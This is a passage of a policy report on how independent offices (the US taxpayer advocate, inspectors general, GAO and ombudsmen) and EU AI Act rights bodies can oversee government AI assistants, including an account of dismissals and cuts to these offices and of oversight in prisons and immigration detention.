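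People who want binding orders would get less than they want. A pause does not help people the assistant has already misled, and the agency could correct the answer on the first day but refuse to contact them. The New Zealand mechanism would suit these cases, because a recommendation to trace the users and reopen their cases would become binding after 20 working days unless a minister publicly rejected it and gave reasons that a court could review. Parliament would probably still have to decide on large compensation schemes, and the women born in the 1950s have so far received only an apology there.

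## Where the office sits and who can remove its head

The power to pause an agency's AI assistant would be of little use to an official whom a minister could dismiss at will. The job security of an independent office's head depends largely on where the office sits. It can be inside the agency, outside it and answerable to parliament, or part of the legislature's own audit staff.

### Who appoints, pays and dismisses

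The US taxpayer advocate has the least formal protection. The Treasury secretary appoints the advocate after consulting the IRS commissioner, and the advocate reports to the commissioner, according to the IRS manual chapter *1.1.8 Taxpayer Advocate Service* (2025). The law does try to keep IRS insiders out of the job. Except in the advocate's own office, an advocate cannot have worked for the IRS in the two years before appointment or work there for five years after leaving the post.

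The law sets no term for the advocate and no grounds for dismissal. The power to appoint an official normally includes the power to remove them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). So the secretary can presumably dismiss the advocate at any time.

The table compares the advocate with inspectors general of large US departments, Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman and the head of GAO. Section numbers refer to the Internal Revenue Code for the advocate, title 5 of the U.S. Code for inspectors general, the Ombudsman Act 1976 for the Ombudsman and title 31 of the U.S. Code for GAO.

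| | Taxpayer advocate | Inspector general | Commonwealth Ombudsman | Head of GAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Treasury secretary; s. 7803(c) | President, with the Senate's consent; s. 403 | Governor-General, on the government's advice; s. 21 | President, with the Senate's consent; s. 703 |
| Term | None set; s. 7803(c) | None set; s. 403 | Up to seven years, renewable; s. 22 | 15 years, not renewable; s. 703 |
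| Removal | No special rule; s. 7803(c) | President, after 30 days' notice to Congress with reasons; s. 403 | Normally at the request of both houses, for misbehaviour or incapacity; s. 28 | Impeachment, or a joint resolution of Congress for listed causes; s. 703 |
| Budget | Part of the IRS's; yearly appropriation acts | Separate request that Congress can see; s. 406 | Own sum; yearly appropriation acts | Request that the president must forward unchanged; s. 1105 |
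| Access to live systems | Staff use the IRS's account systems; IRS manual 1.1.8 | All agency records; s. 406 | Can demand records and enter premises; ss. 9 and 14 | Agency records, and can sue for them; s. 716 |
| Power over single cases | Can order relief; s. 7811 | Investigates and reports; s. 404 | Recommends a remedy; s. 15 | None over citizens' cases, evaluates programmes; s. 717 |
| Speed | Up to 270 days for a disputed directive; s. 7803(c) and IRS procedures | Congress hears of a flagrant problem within seven days; s. 405 | No deadline in the Act; about six months for the first 2025 report | No deadline in title 31; almost two years for the audit of AI at the IRS |

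The lower house of the Dutch parliament elects the National Ombudsman for a renewable six-year term. The head of Britain's Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman (PHSO) serves a single term of up to seven years and can normally be dismissed only if both Houses of Parliament ask for it.

### What an office gains and loses by its position

In *Offices of Goodness* (2014), law professor Margo Schlanger studied offices like the civil rights office she had run at the US Department of Homeland Security. Such an office promotes a goal other than its agency's main mission, such as civil rights in a security department, and can advise but not give orders. Its staff need influence, which they get by being useful and hearing about plans early. They also need to stay committed to their cause, which is hard when they depend on colleagues' goodwill. They have to object sometimes for the office to have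 a purpose, but colleagues stop inviting them to meetings if they object to everything.

Schlanger thought outside support, such as a duty to report to Congress or links with advocacy groups, could help. Such support did not save her old office, which Homeland Security moved to close in 2025.

The taxpayer advocate can give orders, so she has more authority than the offices Schlanger described, but she depends on the agency in similar ways. The National Taxpayer Advocate's *2026 Purple Book* (2025) makes two proposals about her own office, according to the tax blog Federal Tax Procedure (2026). One would confirm that she may hire her own legal counsel. The lawyers assigned to her programme now belong to the agency's Office of Chief Counsel, so if she argued that a voicebot's answer was legally wrong, she might have to rely on the agency's own lawyers. The other proposal would clarify her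 authority over personnel decisions, which the law expressly gives her only for employees of her local offices.

Sherman Funk, who served as inspector general at two departments, compared answering to both the agency's head and Congress to straddling a barbed-wire fence. In *Monitoring Government* (1993), the political scientist Paul Light argued that this position pushes inspectors general towards audits and investigations with quick, countable results, and away from slower work on why programmes fail. Shirin Sinnar's study of their national security reviews, *Protecting Rights from Within?* (2013), found that inspectors general could expose abuses and bring about some reforms, but did much less to get victims a remedy. An audit might similarly prove that a chatbot had misled 20,000 people without getting any of them a new deadline.

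An ombudsman does not depend on the agency for a salary or promotion, and complainants have more reason to trust an outsider. But outsiders tend to learn about problems late. The Dutch Ombudsman received the lawyer's complaint about the 232 families about 19 months after the benefits office recorded the decision to stop their payments.

GAO's head has the strongest tenure of the four, but Congress cannot give GAO much power over agencies. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the US Supreme Court held that an official Congress can remove may not exercise executive power. Congress could therefore let GAO read every instruction in a federal chatbot, but probably could not let it order the chatbot's suspension.

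### The Venice Principles

The main international standard for ombudsmen deals with many of these weaknesses. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, adopted 25 principles in March 2019. They do not bind governments, but they are fairly specific about how to protect an office:

- **Appointment:** Parliament should preferably elect the ombudsman by more than a simple majority, after an open call for candidates.
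- **Term:** The ombudsman should serve longer than the body that makes the appointment, preferably for a single term of at least seven years.
- **Removal:** The law should list the grounds, which should cover only incapacity and misconduct. A vote to remove the ombudsman should need at least as large a majority as the election did.
- **Budget:** The ombudsman should propose a budget, and the government should not cut it during the year unless it is cutting other state institutions too.
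- **Access:** The ombudsman should have an enforceable right to documents and databases, including confidential ones.

The principles also extend to public services that private companies deliver, which would help with an assistant that runs on a company's model.

The Dutch Ombudsman comes fairly close to these standards, although his six-year term is a year shorter than the preferred minimum and the lower house can renew it. In Australia, which is not in the Council of Europe, the government chooses the Ombudsman and can offer a second term, which gives an Ombudsman who wants one a reason to avoid upsetting ministers. The US taxpayer advocate is not a parliamentary ombudsman, and if held to the same standards would fall short on appointment, term, removal and budget.

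A right to access databases would let an ombudsman read an assistant's logs and configuration, but it would not by itself ensure that anyone told the ombudsman when the agency changed them.

### Seventeen dismissals and a law without a remedy

On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, including those at all but two cabinet departments. Each received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*. Their agencies then cut their access to devices, networks and buildings.

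Congress had tightened the rules only about two years earlier, after dismissals in Trump's first term. A 2022 amendment requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and "detailed and case-specific reasons", as Law & Crime reported, but Trump gave neither.

Eight of the inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes concluded that the president had broken the law but refused to reinstate them. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) quotes her reasoning that "inability to perform their duties for 30 days is not irreparable harm". Had she reinstated them, the president could have given the proper notice and dismissed them again a month later.

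Reyes paused the rest of the case until the Supreme Court ruled on presidential removal power. In July 2026 she told both sides to prepare requests for summary judgment, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. The plaintiffs had also asked for back pay, but that would not restore the oversight their departments lost.

Thirty days' notice before dismissal could matter a good deal to an inspector general about to publish an audit of a chatbot, and to members of Congress who want to see it. But the notice rule does not protect the inspector general if a president can ignore it and the courts will not reverse the dismissal.

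The president also chose the replacements. By May 2025 he had nominated new inspectors general for four of the plaintiffs' agencies. His choice for the Department of Labor, Anthony D'Esposito, was a former Republican congressman, although the law requires the president to choose inspectors general without regard to political affiliation.

### What *Trump v. Slaughter* leaves open

Congress might try to prevent such dismissals by allowing them only for serious misconduct, but the Supreme Court made that much harder on 29 June 2026. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, it ruled six to three that Congress could not limit the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had allowed such limits.

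The majority reasoned that the constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove the people who exercise it. An agency exercises that power, for example, when it makes rules for private parties, decides cases against them or sues them. The Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to apply to dozens of similar commissions. The court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, whose governors kept their protection in a separate decision the same day.

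The case did not concern inspectors general or the taxpayer advocate, so its effect on them is uncertain. Inspectors general mostly investigate the government rather than regulate private parties. Chief Justice Roberts acknowledged that some offices may have no executive power, but his examples were the courts and the Federal Reserve, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Judge Reyes had not decided whether even the 30-day notice rule was constitutional.

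The advocate is probably an "inferior officer", one who works under a senior official such as a department head. The court has let Congress restrict the dismissal of some inferior officers. In *Slaughter*, it did not decide whether Congress still can, or whether the president can directly remove someone whom a department head appointed. Protection from dismissal might survive a challenge if the advocate's orders bound only the IRS. An order that also bound the company running a voicebot would look more like executive power over a private party.

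Congress has other ways to protect oversight. It can require Senate consent for inferior officers, including the advocate, so a secretary who wanted a more compliant replacement would need the Senate's approval. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for how agencies do their work. A law could require every agency to record changes to its assistant and send copies to Congress's auditor within a day. That duty would apply no matter who headed the agency or the advocate's office.

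### Cuts without a dismissal

Erin Collins has kept her job without any of these protections. In June 2026 she was still publicly criticising the IRS, although she also thought the filing season had gone better than expected. AP's *IRS did better than expected in tax season after slashing staff* (2026) reported her finding that only 19% of calls to the line for identity theft victims got through.

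Her office has fared worse, shrinking from 1,971 employees to 1,475 during 2025. At that fiscal year's caseload of 229,760, the number of cases per employee would rise from about 117 to 156. The government does not seem to have singled the office out, because the IRS as a whole lost a slightly larger share of its staff. But when an agency shrinks, people usually have more trouble with it and need the advocate more. Most of the office's staff were also furloughed for over a month during the government shutdown that autumn. Collins, the National Taxpayer Advocate, explained that this delayed the annual report to Congress.

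The Taxpayer Advocacy Panel, a group of about 75 volunteers who collect complaints and suggestions from the public, announced a "temporary administrative suspension" from 13 February 2026 and stopped accepting new issues. Three weeks later, the IRS announced in the Federal Register that the Treasury would re-establish the panel for two years. The panel could not meet without a new charter, which the agency could not file until a week after the notice, so the gap lasted at least 27 days. The panel was due to hold open meetings again in June and September.

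The suspension was short, and the panel costs only about $1.6 million a year. But the suspension shows how much an advisory body can depend on the agency it advises, since the IRS's chief executive had to approve the case for keeping the panel. The panel had also done the kind of work an AI assistant needs. According to the notice, its members helped make payment-plan letters clearer about the right to appeal.

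### Putting someone next to the configuration

Where the office sits matters more for an assistant than for a leaflet, because an agency can change an assistant's answers in an afternoon. Suppose an agency adds an instruction that makes its benefits assistant leave out appeal deadlines, and 200 people a day ask about appeals. An embedded advocate who sees the change the next morning can object after 200 conversations, while an ombudsman who waits four months for enough complaints will start after about 24,000.

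The taxpayer advocate's staff already use the same account system as other IRS employees, so letting them see changes to the agency's voicebots would be a small step. But the agency would still control the login, choose the supplier and negotiate the contract. Its IT department, which lost 31% of its staff in 2025, would maintain the connection. The dismissed inspectors general immediately lost access to agency networks.

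An ombudsman could station its own employees inside the agency. The ombudsman would hire, pay and dismiss them, and the agency would have to give them a desk and read-only access to the assistant's configuration and logs. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, and moves them after at most seven years so that they do not grow too close to the people they inspect. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to host outside evaluators, who would also see systems early but depend on the host for access.

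Schlanger's argument suggests that agency staff may say less in front of someone who reports to an outsider, and may discuss sensitive changes before writing them into the system. Someone with a right to see the configuration would see the change but not the discussion that led to it. An adviser who belongs to the agency might have talked colleagues out of the change during that discussion.

Money is also a problem, because a team of three at each of ten agencies would need 30 people, which is a lot for a small ombudsman's office. Parliament would have to fund the teams directly, because an agency that paid for them could cut them along with its own staff. A cheaper version would place nobody in the agency. The assistant's software would copy each configuration change to the ombudsman's server, and the ombudsman's staff would review those that affected appeals or access to a person. They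 would see the changes promptly but would have to work out the reasons themselves.

In the United States, no single office could easily have both a head with secure tenure and the power to give orders. An office under Congress cannot exercise executive power, and the president can probably dismiss the head of an office that does. Congress could instead divide the work between GAO, which would receive the copies and publish what it found, and the taxpayer advocate, who would use her existing powers to order relief and demand changes. The Treasury secretary could still dismiss an advocate over an inconvenient order, but GAO would have the evidence behind the order, and the secretary could not withdraw it.

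## What rights bodies can demand under the EU AI Act

Article 77 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, gives some independent offices a right to information about AI systems, regardless of who appoints or can dismiss their heads. The right belongs to fundamental rights bodies, the national authorities that supervise or enforce rights such as non-discrimination. Market surveillance authorities, not these bodies, enforce the Act itself, and they can order a company or agency to correct or withdraw an AI system.

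The Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, including systems for several uses listed in Annex III. It distinguishes between a system's provider, which develops it or launches it under its own name, and its deployer, which uses it. A benefits agency that commissions an assistant and puts its own name on it can be both.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, amended the Act and rewrote much of Article 77.

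### From a request to a technical test

If an equality body hears that a benefits agency's AI system underestimates what deaf claimants need, it can ask the market surveillance authority for the information or documents it needs to do its job. The authority must provide access to them in accessible language and a machine-readable format. If the authority does not have them, it must get them from the provider or deployer "without undue delay".

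The documents might show that nobody tested the system on deaf claimants' cases, but they would not show whether it treats those claimants worse. If the documents are not enough to establish whether someone has broken EU law on fundamental rights, the body can make a reasoned request for technical testing. The authority must then organise the test within a reasonable time and with the body's "close involvement", under Article 77(3) as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act.

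The rights body needs a say in the design of the test. Suppose the system decides 95% of hearing claimants' cases correctly but only 60% of deaf claimants' cases, and deaf people make up 2% of claimants. Its overall accuracy is 94.3% (0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 60%), so a test that measured only the average would barely show the problem.

The Act does not define "close involvement" or "a reasonable time". Under a draft note on Article 77, which national officials discussed in December 2025, close involvement meant consulting the body on the test plan and sharing detailed results with it. A reasonable time could depend partly on the authority's own capacity. The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC) wanted maximum time limits and a fast track for urgent risks. Its *Observations on the draft revised Interpretative Note* (2025) also argued that documents a rights body cannot understand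 should count as insufficient, which would itself justify a test.

### What changed from the 2024 text

The original version of the European Union's *Article 77 Powers of authorities protecting fundamental rights* (2024) let a rights body request documents and required it only to inform the market surveillance authority. The text did not specify whom to ask, and IHREC understood it to allow requests directly to providers and deployers. But the power was limited to documents about the high-risk systems in Annex III.

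The 2026 version covers information as well as documents and is no longer limited to Annex III systems. It also requires the authority to grant access, but the body must now make its request to the authority.

The European Union justified the change as a way to clarify who can use Article 77 and to strengthen cooperation. There are also practical arguments for it, since the authority may already have the file and can stop several bodies from asking one agency for the same papers. A foreign supplier is more likely to ignore a small equality body than an authority that can take its product off the market.

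IHREC objected that the proposal would make the authority a gatekeeper that could delay requests, refuse them or filter the information. It also feared the extra work would strain the authorities. An authority that answers to a minister may be particularly reluctant to press another part of the same government for embarrassing documents.

The effect of the change depends on a body's other powers, which Article 77 leaves intact. According to the regulation's preamble, rights bodies can still go directly to providers and deployers where other EU or national law allows it. An ombudsman who can already compel a benefits agency to hand over its files therefore loses little, but an equality body without such a power has lost the direct access to providers and deployers that IHREC read the 2024 text as granting.

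### The listed bodies and their resources

Each EU country had to publish a list of its fundamental rights bodies by 2 November 2024. Ireland listed nine. Five are the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC), the general Ombudsman, and the ombudsmen for children, the defence forces, and financial services and pensions. The other four regulate data protection, the media, elections and the environment.

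A body qualifies for a country's list if it supervises or enforces EU law that protects fundamental rights, as equality bodies and data protection authorities usually do. Countries do not have to list a body just because it is an ombudsman. An ombudsman who deals mostly with delays and wrong advice fits the description less clearly, so one country could reasonably list its ombudsman while another does not.

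Being on the list does not give a rights body any funding. IHREC told the Irish government that the new information rights, testing and cooperation would require stable funding. Two EU directives from 2024 require countries to give equality bodies adequate staff, technology and money, but the directives do not cover an ombudsman who is not also an equality body. The 2026 regulation provides for adequate resources for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises some AI systems, but not for rights bodies. A body without technical staff may have to rely on the market surveillance authority to explain the documents as well as supply them.

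### Changing a system that complies with the Act

If a market surveillance authority has good reason to think that an AI system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must check whether the system complies with the Act. If the danger is to fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the relevant rights body and cooperate with it. If the system does not comply, the authority must order the provider or deployer to correct or withdraw it, normally within 15 working days.

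A high-risk system can pass this check and still harm people. For example, an eligibility system might have complete documents and good average accuracy but regularly misread claims from people who write the national language poorly. Under Article 82, the authority consults the rights body and, if it finds that the system still poses a risk, must require changes that remove the risk. The European Commission then reviews whether the measure was justified.

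This is one of the Act's most useful provisions for a rights body, because an agency cannot defend a harmful system just by showing that it followed the rules. But the body only has a right to be consulted, so it cannot order a change to the system or veto a decision to leave it unchanged.

### Secrecy in police and migration systems

A rights body that obtains material under Article 77 must keep it confidential under Article 78, which protects trade secrets and source code among other things. An ombudsman who normally publishes the evidence behind a finding may therefore have to leave some of it out.

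The rules are stricter for high-risk systems in biometrics, law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. If a police, immigration or asylum authority is itself the provider, the technical documentation must stay on its premises. The market surveillance authority can see it immediately or obtain a copy, but only through staff with the right security clearance. Read literally, these rules deny access to a rights body investigating discrimination, unless another law grants it.

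Other information about these systems can be hard to obtain. Where police or migration authorities use them and disclosure would endanger public and national security, a regulator that receives confidential information from another authority must consult that authority and the deployer before disclosing it. Regulators must not exchange sensitive operational data. Rights bodies also cannot directly open the restricted sections of the public EU database of AI systems. IHREC suggested that market surveillance authorities give rights bodies summaries or redacted extracts.

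### Complaints and explanations

Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but the article does not guarantee the complainant a decision or a remedy. Someone who complains to an ombudsman would normally expect at least a finding. Organisations can complain as well as individuals, so a rights body could use Article 85 to press a reluctant authority to investigate.

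Article 86 gives individuals a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about them on the output of a high-risk system in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain what part the AI played and the main elements of the decision.

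If an agency refused a woman housing benefit, she could use this right to learn that the system had counted her lodger as a partner, and then contest that point in an appeal. But if an assistant told her she wouldn't qualify and she never applied, there would be no decision to explain.

### Which benefits assistants are high-risk

Point 5(a) of Annex III covers AI systems that public authorities use to "evaluate the eligibility" of people for essential public assistance benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them (European Union, 2024). *Recital 58* explains that these systems are included because people who apply for such benefits usually depend on them and are in a vulnerable position.

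Under Article 6(3), a system covered by point 5(a) is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does a narrow procedural task or only prepares for an assessment. A system that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their health or finances, never qualifies for this exemption.

A chatbot that explains the income limit for housing benefit does not evaluate anyone's eligibility, so it falls outside point 5(a) even if it gives thousands of people the wrong limit. The exemption in Article 6(3) is therefore irrelevant.

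An assistant that collects a claimant's income, rent and health details and recommends a decision to an official is clearly covered. The official's right to disagree probably doesn't change that. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat a recruitment tool as high-risk when its scores heavily influence who advances, even if a person formally reviews the candidates. The benefits assistant is also unlikely to qualify for the exemption because it probably profiles claimants.

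The hardest case is an assistant that asks the same questions but gives its answer, such as "you probably don't qualify", only to the claimant. Two of the Commission's examples would help an agency argue that such an assistant is not high-risk. According to the Commission, point 5(a) does not cover a system that uses anonymised data to match people with suitable support services and pre-fill their applications. The draft guidelines also exclude a tool that helps job applicants improve their CVs, because only the applicant sees the advice and the employer does not control the tool.

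But a benefits agency does control its assistant, and "you probably don't qualify" is an evaluation of eligibility in the ordinary sense of the words. A claimant may believe the assistant and never apply, which saves the agency money without a formal refusal. Point 5(a) is better read as covering this assistant, although an agency could reasonably argue that it doesn't.

| What the assistant does | Covered by point 5(a)? | Exempt under Article 6(3)? | High-risk? |
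|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the rules for a benefit | No | Does not arise | No |
| Suggests services from anonymised data and pre-fills forms | No, on the Commission's draft view | Does not arise | No |
| Confirms that a claim includes every required document | Arguably | Probably, as a narrow procedural task | Probably not |
| Tells a claimant whether they probably qualify | Probably | Probably not, especially if it profiles people | Probably |
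| Recommends a decision to an official | Yes | No | Yes |

Many government assistants do not deal with benefits. Tax chatbots mostly fall outside point 5(a), as would an agent that issues residency certificates, such as Ukraine's Diia.AI.

The classification also depends on the provider's intended purpose, as described in its instructions and publicity. An agency might therefore call its eligibility checker a "guide", so a rights body would benefit from comparing the description with real conversations. If a provider claims the exemption in Article 6(3), it must document its reasons and register the system in the EU database. The Commission had proposed ending this registration, IHREC objected, and lawmakers kept a simpler version. But a chatbot outside Annex III does not have to be registered, so a rights body cannot rely on the database to find every assistant an agency uses.

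These examples could still change. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July.

### When the duties begin

The duties for high-risk systems in Annex III start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than first planned. The European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 77 has applied since August 2026. However, a rights body that uses it before the end of 2027 may find little to request, because providers do not yet have to produce the documents required for high-risk systems.

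Some assistants will have longer to comply. An agency that launches an eligibility assistant in November 2027, for example, has until 2 August 2030 if it does not significantly change the assistant's design. Replacing the language model might well count as a significant change, but adding a sentence to the assistant's instructions probably would not.

### What is left for an ordinary chatbot

Since the 2026 amendment, a rights body can also use Article 77 to ask about a chatbot that is not high-risk. The request may produce very little, because the article covers information and documents "created or maintained" under the Act, and the Act requires hardly any for such a chatbot. The agency will have a configuration and perhaps conversation logs, but it keeps these to run the service, not because the Act requires them. The right to technical testing covers only high-risk systems, as do Articles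 82 and 86.

The agency must still tell users that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A market surveillance authority can enforce that rule and investigate a chatbot that endangers fundamental rights. But the authority can only require compliance with the Act, which does not oblige agencies to make sure a chatbot gives the right appeal deadline.

A rights body would therefore have to rely on older powers if a chatbot gave someone a wrong deadline. An ombudsman can investigate the error as maladministration. An equality body can use discrimination law if the chatbot serves some groups worse than others, and a data protection authority can examine what happens to personal data in the logs. For a chatbot that explains benefit rules, these powers are likely to matter more than the AI Act.

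### Assistants from the company that built the model

The 2026 amendments also changed who supervises some assistants. The AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for supervising AI systems built on a general-purpose model if the same company or corporate group developed both. It also supervises AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines.

If an agency buys a ready-made benefits assistant from the company that developed the underlying language model, the AI Office supervises that company. If another agency builds its own assistant on the same model, the national authority supervises the agency. The exceptions that leave a system with national authorities cover certain regulated products, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and some systems provided by police, border authorities or financial institutions, but there is no exception for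 benefits.

The amended text does not settle whether an agency can change who supervises the ready-made assistant by putting its own name on it. The Act's definition of a provider includes a public authority that has a system developed and launches it under its own name. An agency whose name is on the assistant could therefore argue that it is the assistant's provider, and that the model and the assistant have different providers.

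An agency that only deploys the assistant remains under national supervision even when the AI Office supervises the supplier. If the assistant gives a wrong deadline, the national authority is responsible for the case when the agency's instructions caused the error, and the AI Office is responsible when the supplier's software did. A rights body often won't know the cause when it starts investigating, so it may have to ask both. The AI Office has the powers and responsibilities of a market surveillance authority, which should include answering requests under Article 77.

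The AI Office has stronger powers over large technology companies than most ombudsmen would have. It can order access to a system, make the company preserve data and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. But if a national authority asks it to investigate, it has up to four months to say whether it will. Information from its investigations may be used only for the purposes of the AI Act, which could make it harder for an ombudsman to rely on it in a finding of maladministration.

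## Ombudsmen for people in prison, care homes and immigration detention

An ombudsman can investigate a chatbot that the EU AI Act barely regulates, but usually only after someone complains. To complain, a prisoner may have to ask an officer for the form, then go on living under that officer's control. A care home resident may need help eating from the person she wants to complain about. Bodies that oversee closed institutions have therefore developed safeguards that other ombudsmen rarely need, and an AI assistant in one of these institutions would need similar ones.

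### Why people inside stay silent

Some people fear reprisal with good reason. *Denouncing Into the Void* (Isacson, Cuéllar Torres and Horan, 2026), a report by two groups that help or campaign for migrants, describes a man who reported medical neglect in a US immigration detention centre. He said guards then put him in solitary confinement for several days.

The institution also controls people's communication with the outside world. In September 2026 federal judge Lewis Kaplan issued a permanent injunction over holding rooms in a New York office of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which runs immigration detention. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Opinion Granting Permanent Injunction and Certifying Class* (2026) lists a failure to provide confidential legal calls among ICE's breaches of his earlier orders. Kaplan also found that officials had tried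 to "sanitize the record after the fact", as quoted in The New Republic's *Federal Judge Torches ICE for Mass Detention in “Degrading” Conditions*. An ombudsman who relied on that office's phones and paperwork would have learned little about conditions there.

### Going in without waiting for a complaint

The Optional Protocol to the UN Convention against Torture, in force since 2006, requires each member state to have independent bodies that regularly visit places people are not free to leave. More than 90 states have joined, though not the United States. The visitors choose where to go and whom to interview, and can talk to people without staff present. The protocol does not expressly guarantee unannounced visits, but many of these bodies make them.

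The protocol also forbids reprisals against anyone who gives the visitors information, "whether true or false". Without those words, an institution could punish a complainant on the grounds that the complaint was a lie. In the Nordic countries the parliamentary ombudsman makes these visits, so the office that receives complaints also looks for problems itself. But the system depends on governments letting the visitors in. The UN's visiting body suspended a trip to Australia in October 2022 after two states refused it entry to some facilities, and later abandoned it.

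England and Wales have had a Prisons Ombudsman, now called the Prisons and Probation Ombudsman, since 1994. The office receives 4,000 to 5,000 complaints in a typical year, many of them about lost property, and upholds roughly a third of those it investigates. It also investigates deaths in prison, usually more than 300 a year, and often repeats earlier criticisms, for example that staff underestimated the risk of suicide.

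Prison staff should not normally open a letter to this ombudsman. But a prisoner must first use the prison's own complaints procedure, so staff learn about the problem before the ombudsman does. Independent Monitoring Boards partly make up for this because their members, who are volunteers, can enter a prison at any time and speak to prisoners out of the staff's hearing.

In the United States, the Older Americans Act requires every state to have a long-term care ombudsman for people in nursing homes and similar facilities. Together these offices handle about 200,000 complaints a year and resolve around 70% of them at least partly to the resident's satisfaction. Complaints about attempts to make residents leave are among the most common. Staff and volunteers visit regularly, so a resident can raise a problem without writing or phoning. Federal law gives them private access to residents and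 requires states to ban reprisals.

A long-term care ombudsman normally needs a resident's consent before revealing her name or pursuing her complaint, even if it concerns abuse. This leaves the decision with the person who would face any reprisal. It also means the ombudsman may know about a serious problem but be unable to raise it because no resident will consent.

### A prison law waiting for money

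In the U.S., the *Federal Prison Oversight Act* (2024) combined inspections with a new complaints office. The act covers 122 federal prisons, which hold about 155,000 people according to the Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute. The Justice Department's inspector general must inspect the prisons, with or without warning, and visit high-risk ones more often. The risk score may include assaults, staffing and access to confidential legal calls, among other factors. The Bureau of Prisons has 60 days to respond to each inspection report with a plan to correct the problems.

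The act also provides for an ombudsman inside the Justice Department, whom prisoners, relatives and staff could approach. The ombudsman would have to pass allegations of misconduct to the inspector general and explain in writing any refusal to investigate, but could only recommend a remedy. The act creates a secure hotline and an online form for complaints, according to the *Federal Prison Oversight Act Advocacy Letter* from FAMM, a group that campaigns for sentencing and prison reform.

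The act does not take effect until 90 days after Congress funds it, as Prison Legal News' *Federal Prison Oversight Act Becomes Law* explains. FAMM asked for up to $40 million for the 2026 fiscal year, or about $260 per prisoner. According to FAMM (2026), the January 2026 spending law set aside no money specifically for the act, but the accompanying reports included instructions for the Justice Department to go ahead with planning. No ombudsman appears to have started work by late 2026.

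The inspector general already makes unannounced inspections of some federal prisons under older powers. At a women's prison in Tallahassee in 2023, inspectors found mouldy bread and signs of rodents in the food stores. But the Justice Department has requested $107.5 million for the inspector general in 2027, a cut of 27.8%, while the office is supposed to prepare for regular inspections of every prison.

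### The immigration detention ombudsman

Congress created the Office of the Immigration Detention Ombudsman in 2019. The office was separate from ICE and Customs and Border Protection but belonged to the same department, Homeland Security, and its head reported to the secretary.

The office sent case managers to more than 100 detention centres, often weekly or fortnightly and sometimes unannounced, according to Mother Jones' *Immigrants are dying in ICE detention* (2026). Detainees could walk up to them and talk. The office received 11,384 complaints in fiscal year 2024, most often about medical care, contact with other people and the state of the building. It could get someone a medical appointment but could not force ICE to change a policy.

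The ombudsman's inspections produced very different results from ICE's own. GAO's *Immigration Detention* (2025) covers fiscal years 2022 to 2024. In that period, ICE's detention inspectors rated facilities acceptable or better in 238 of 241 inspections, while the ombudsman's inspectors found that 31 of 33 facilities broke the particular standard they had come to check. These results are compatible because the ombudsman chose facilities in response to a complaint or concern and examined that subject, while ICE could record several faults and still give a passing grade. But the ombudsman's report would have been more informative to a detainee with an untreated infection.

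### The closure of three offices

On 6 March 2025 Homeland Security asked for permission to cut every post in the detention ombudsman's office, the Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties, and the office of the ombudsman for people with visa or citizenship problems. According to *Combined Reply in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (Coogle, Netter and colleagues, 2026), the department argued that the offices' work did not advance its national security mission. On 21 March it sent dismissal notices to over 300 employees.

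A department spokesperson called the offices "internal adversaries that slow down operations". Schlanger replied that Congress had created the civil rights office to slow operations that threatened people's rights.

Isacson and colleagues worked out from court documents that the detention ombudsman's staff had fallen from 118 to five by December 2025. The civil rights office's staff fell from 147 to about 30, nearly all of them contractors, and the visa and citizenship ombudsman's from 40 to two. The detention ombudsman's remaining staff carried out 22 inspections that year, but they gave a few days' notice of each and took no medical experts.

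The loss of the visits almost stopped complaints. The office stopped accepting complaints by post or email, and its web form was available only in English. In fiscal year 2023 it had received 12,664 complaints, only 282 of them through the web form. In the nine months after the dismissals it received 280 in total, a rate of about 373 a year, so people were probably using the form slightly more than before. The complaints that disappeared were those detainees had made in other ways, and the acting deputy ombudsman attributed the fall mainly to the absence of case workers.

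By June 2025, the department had also taken down notices in detention centres about how to complain. Under another new policy, the offices recorded a complaint but did not investigate it if the complainant was no longer in ICE custody. ICE could therefore end an investigation, intentionally or not, by deporting the complainant.

Three non-profit groups sued in April 2025, arguing that the department could not abolish offices Congress had created. The government replied that it had only realigned them. In May, Judge Ana Reyes, who was also hearing the case brought by the dismissed inspectors general, declined to stop the dismissal of the offices' staff but ordered the department to announce publicly that the offices were still open. According to Public Citizen's *Kennedy Human Rights Center v. Mullin*, an account by the groups' lawyers, the groups asked for a final judgment in January 2026.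 The account mentions no ruling.

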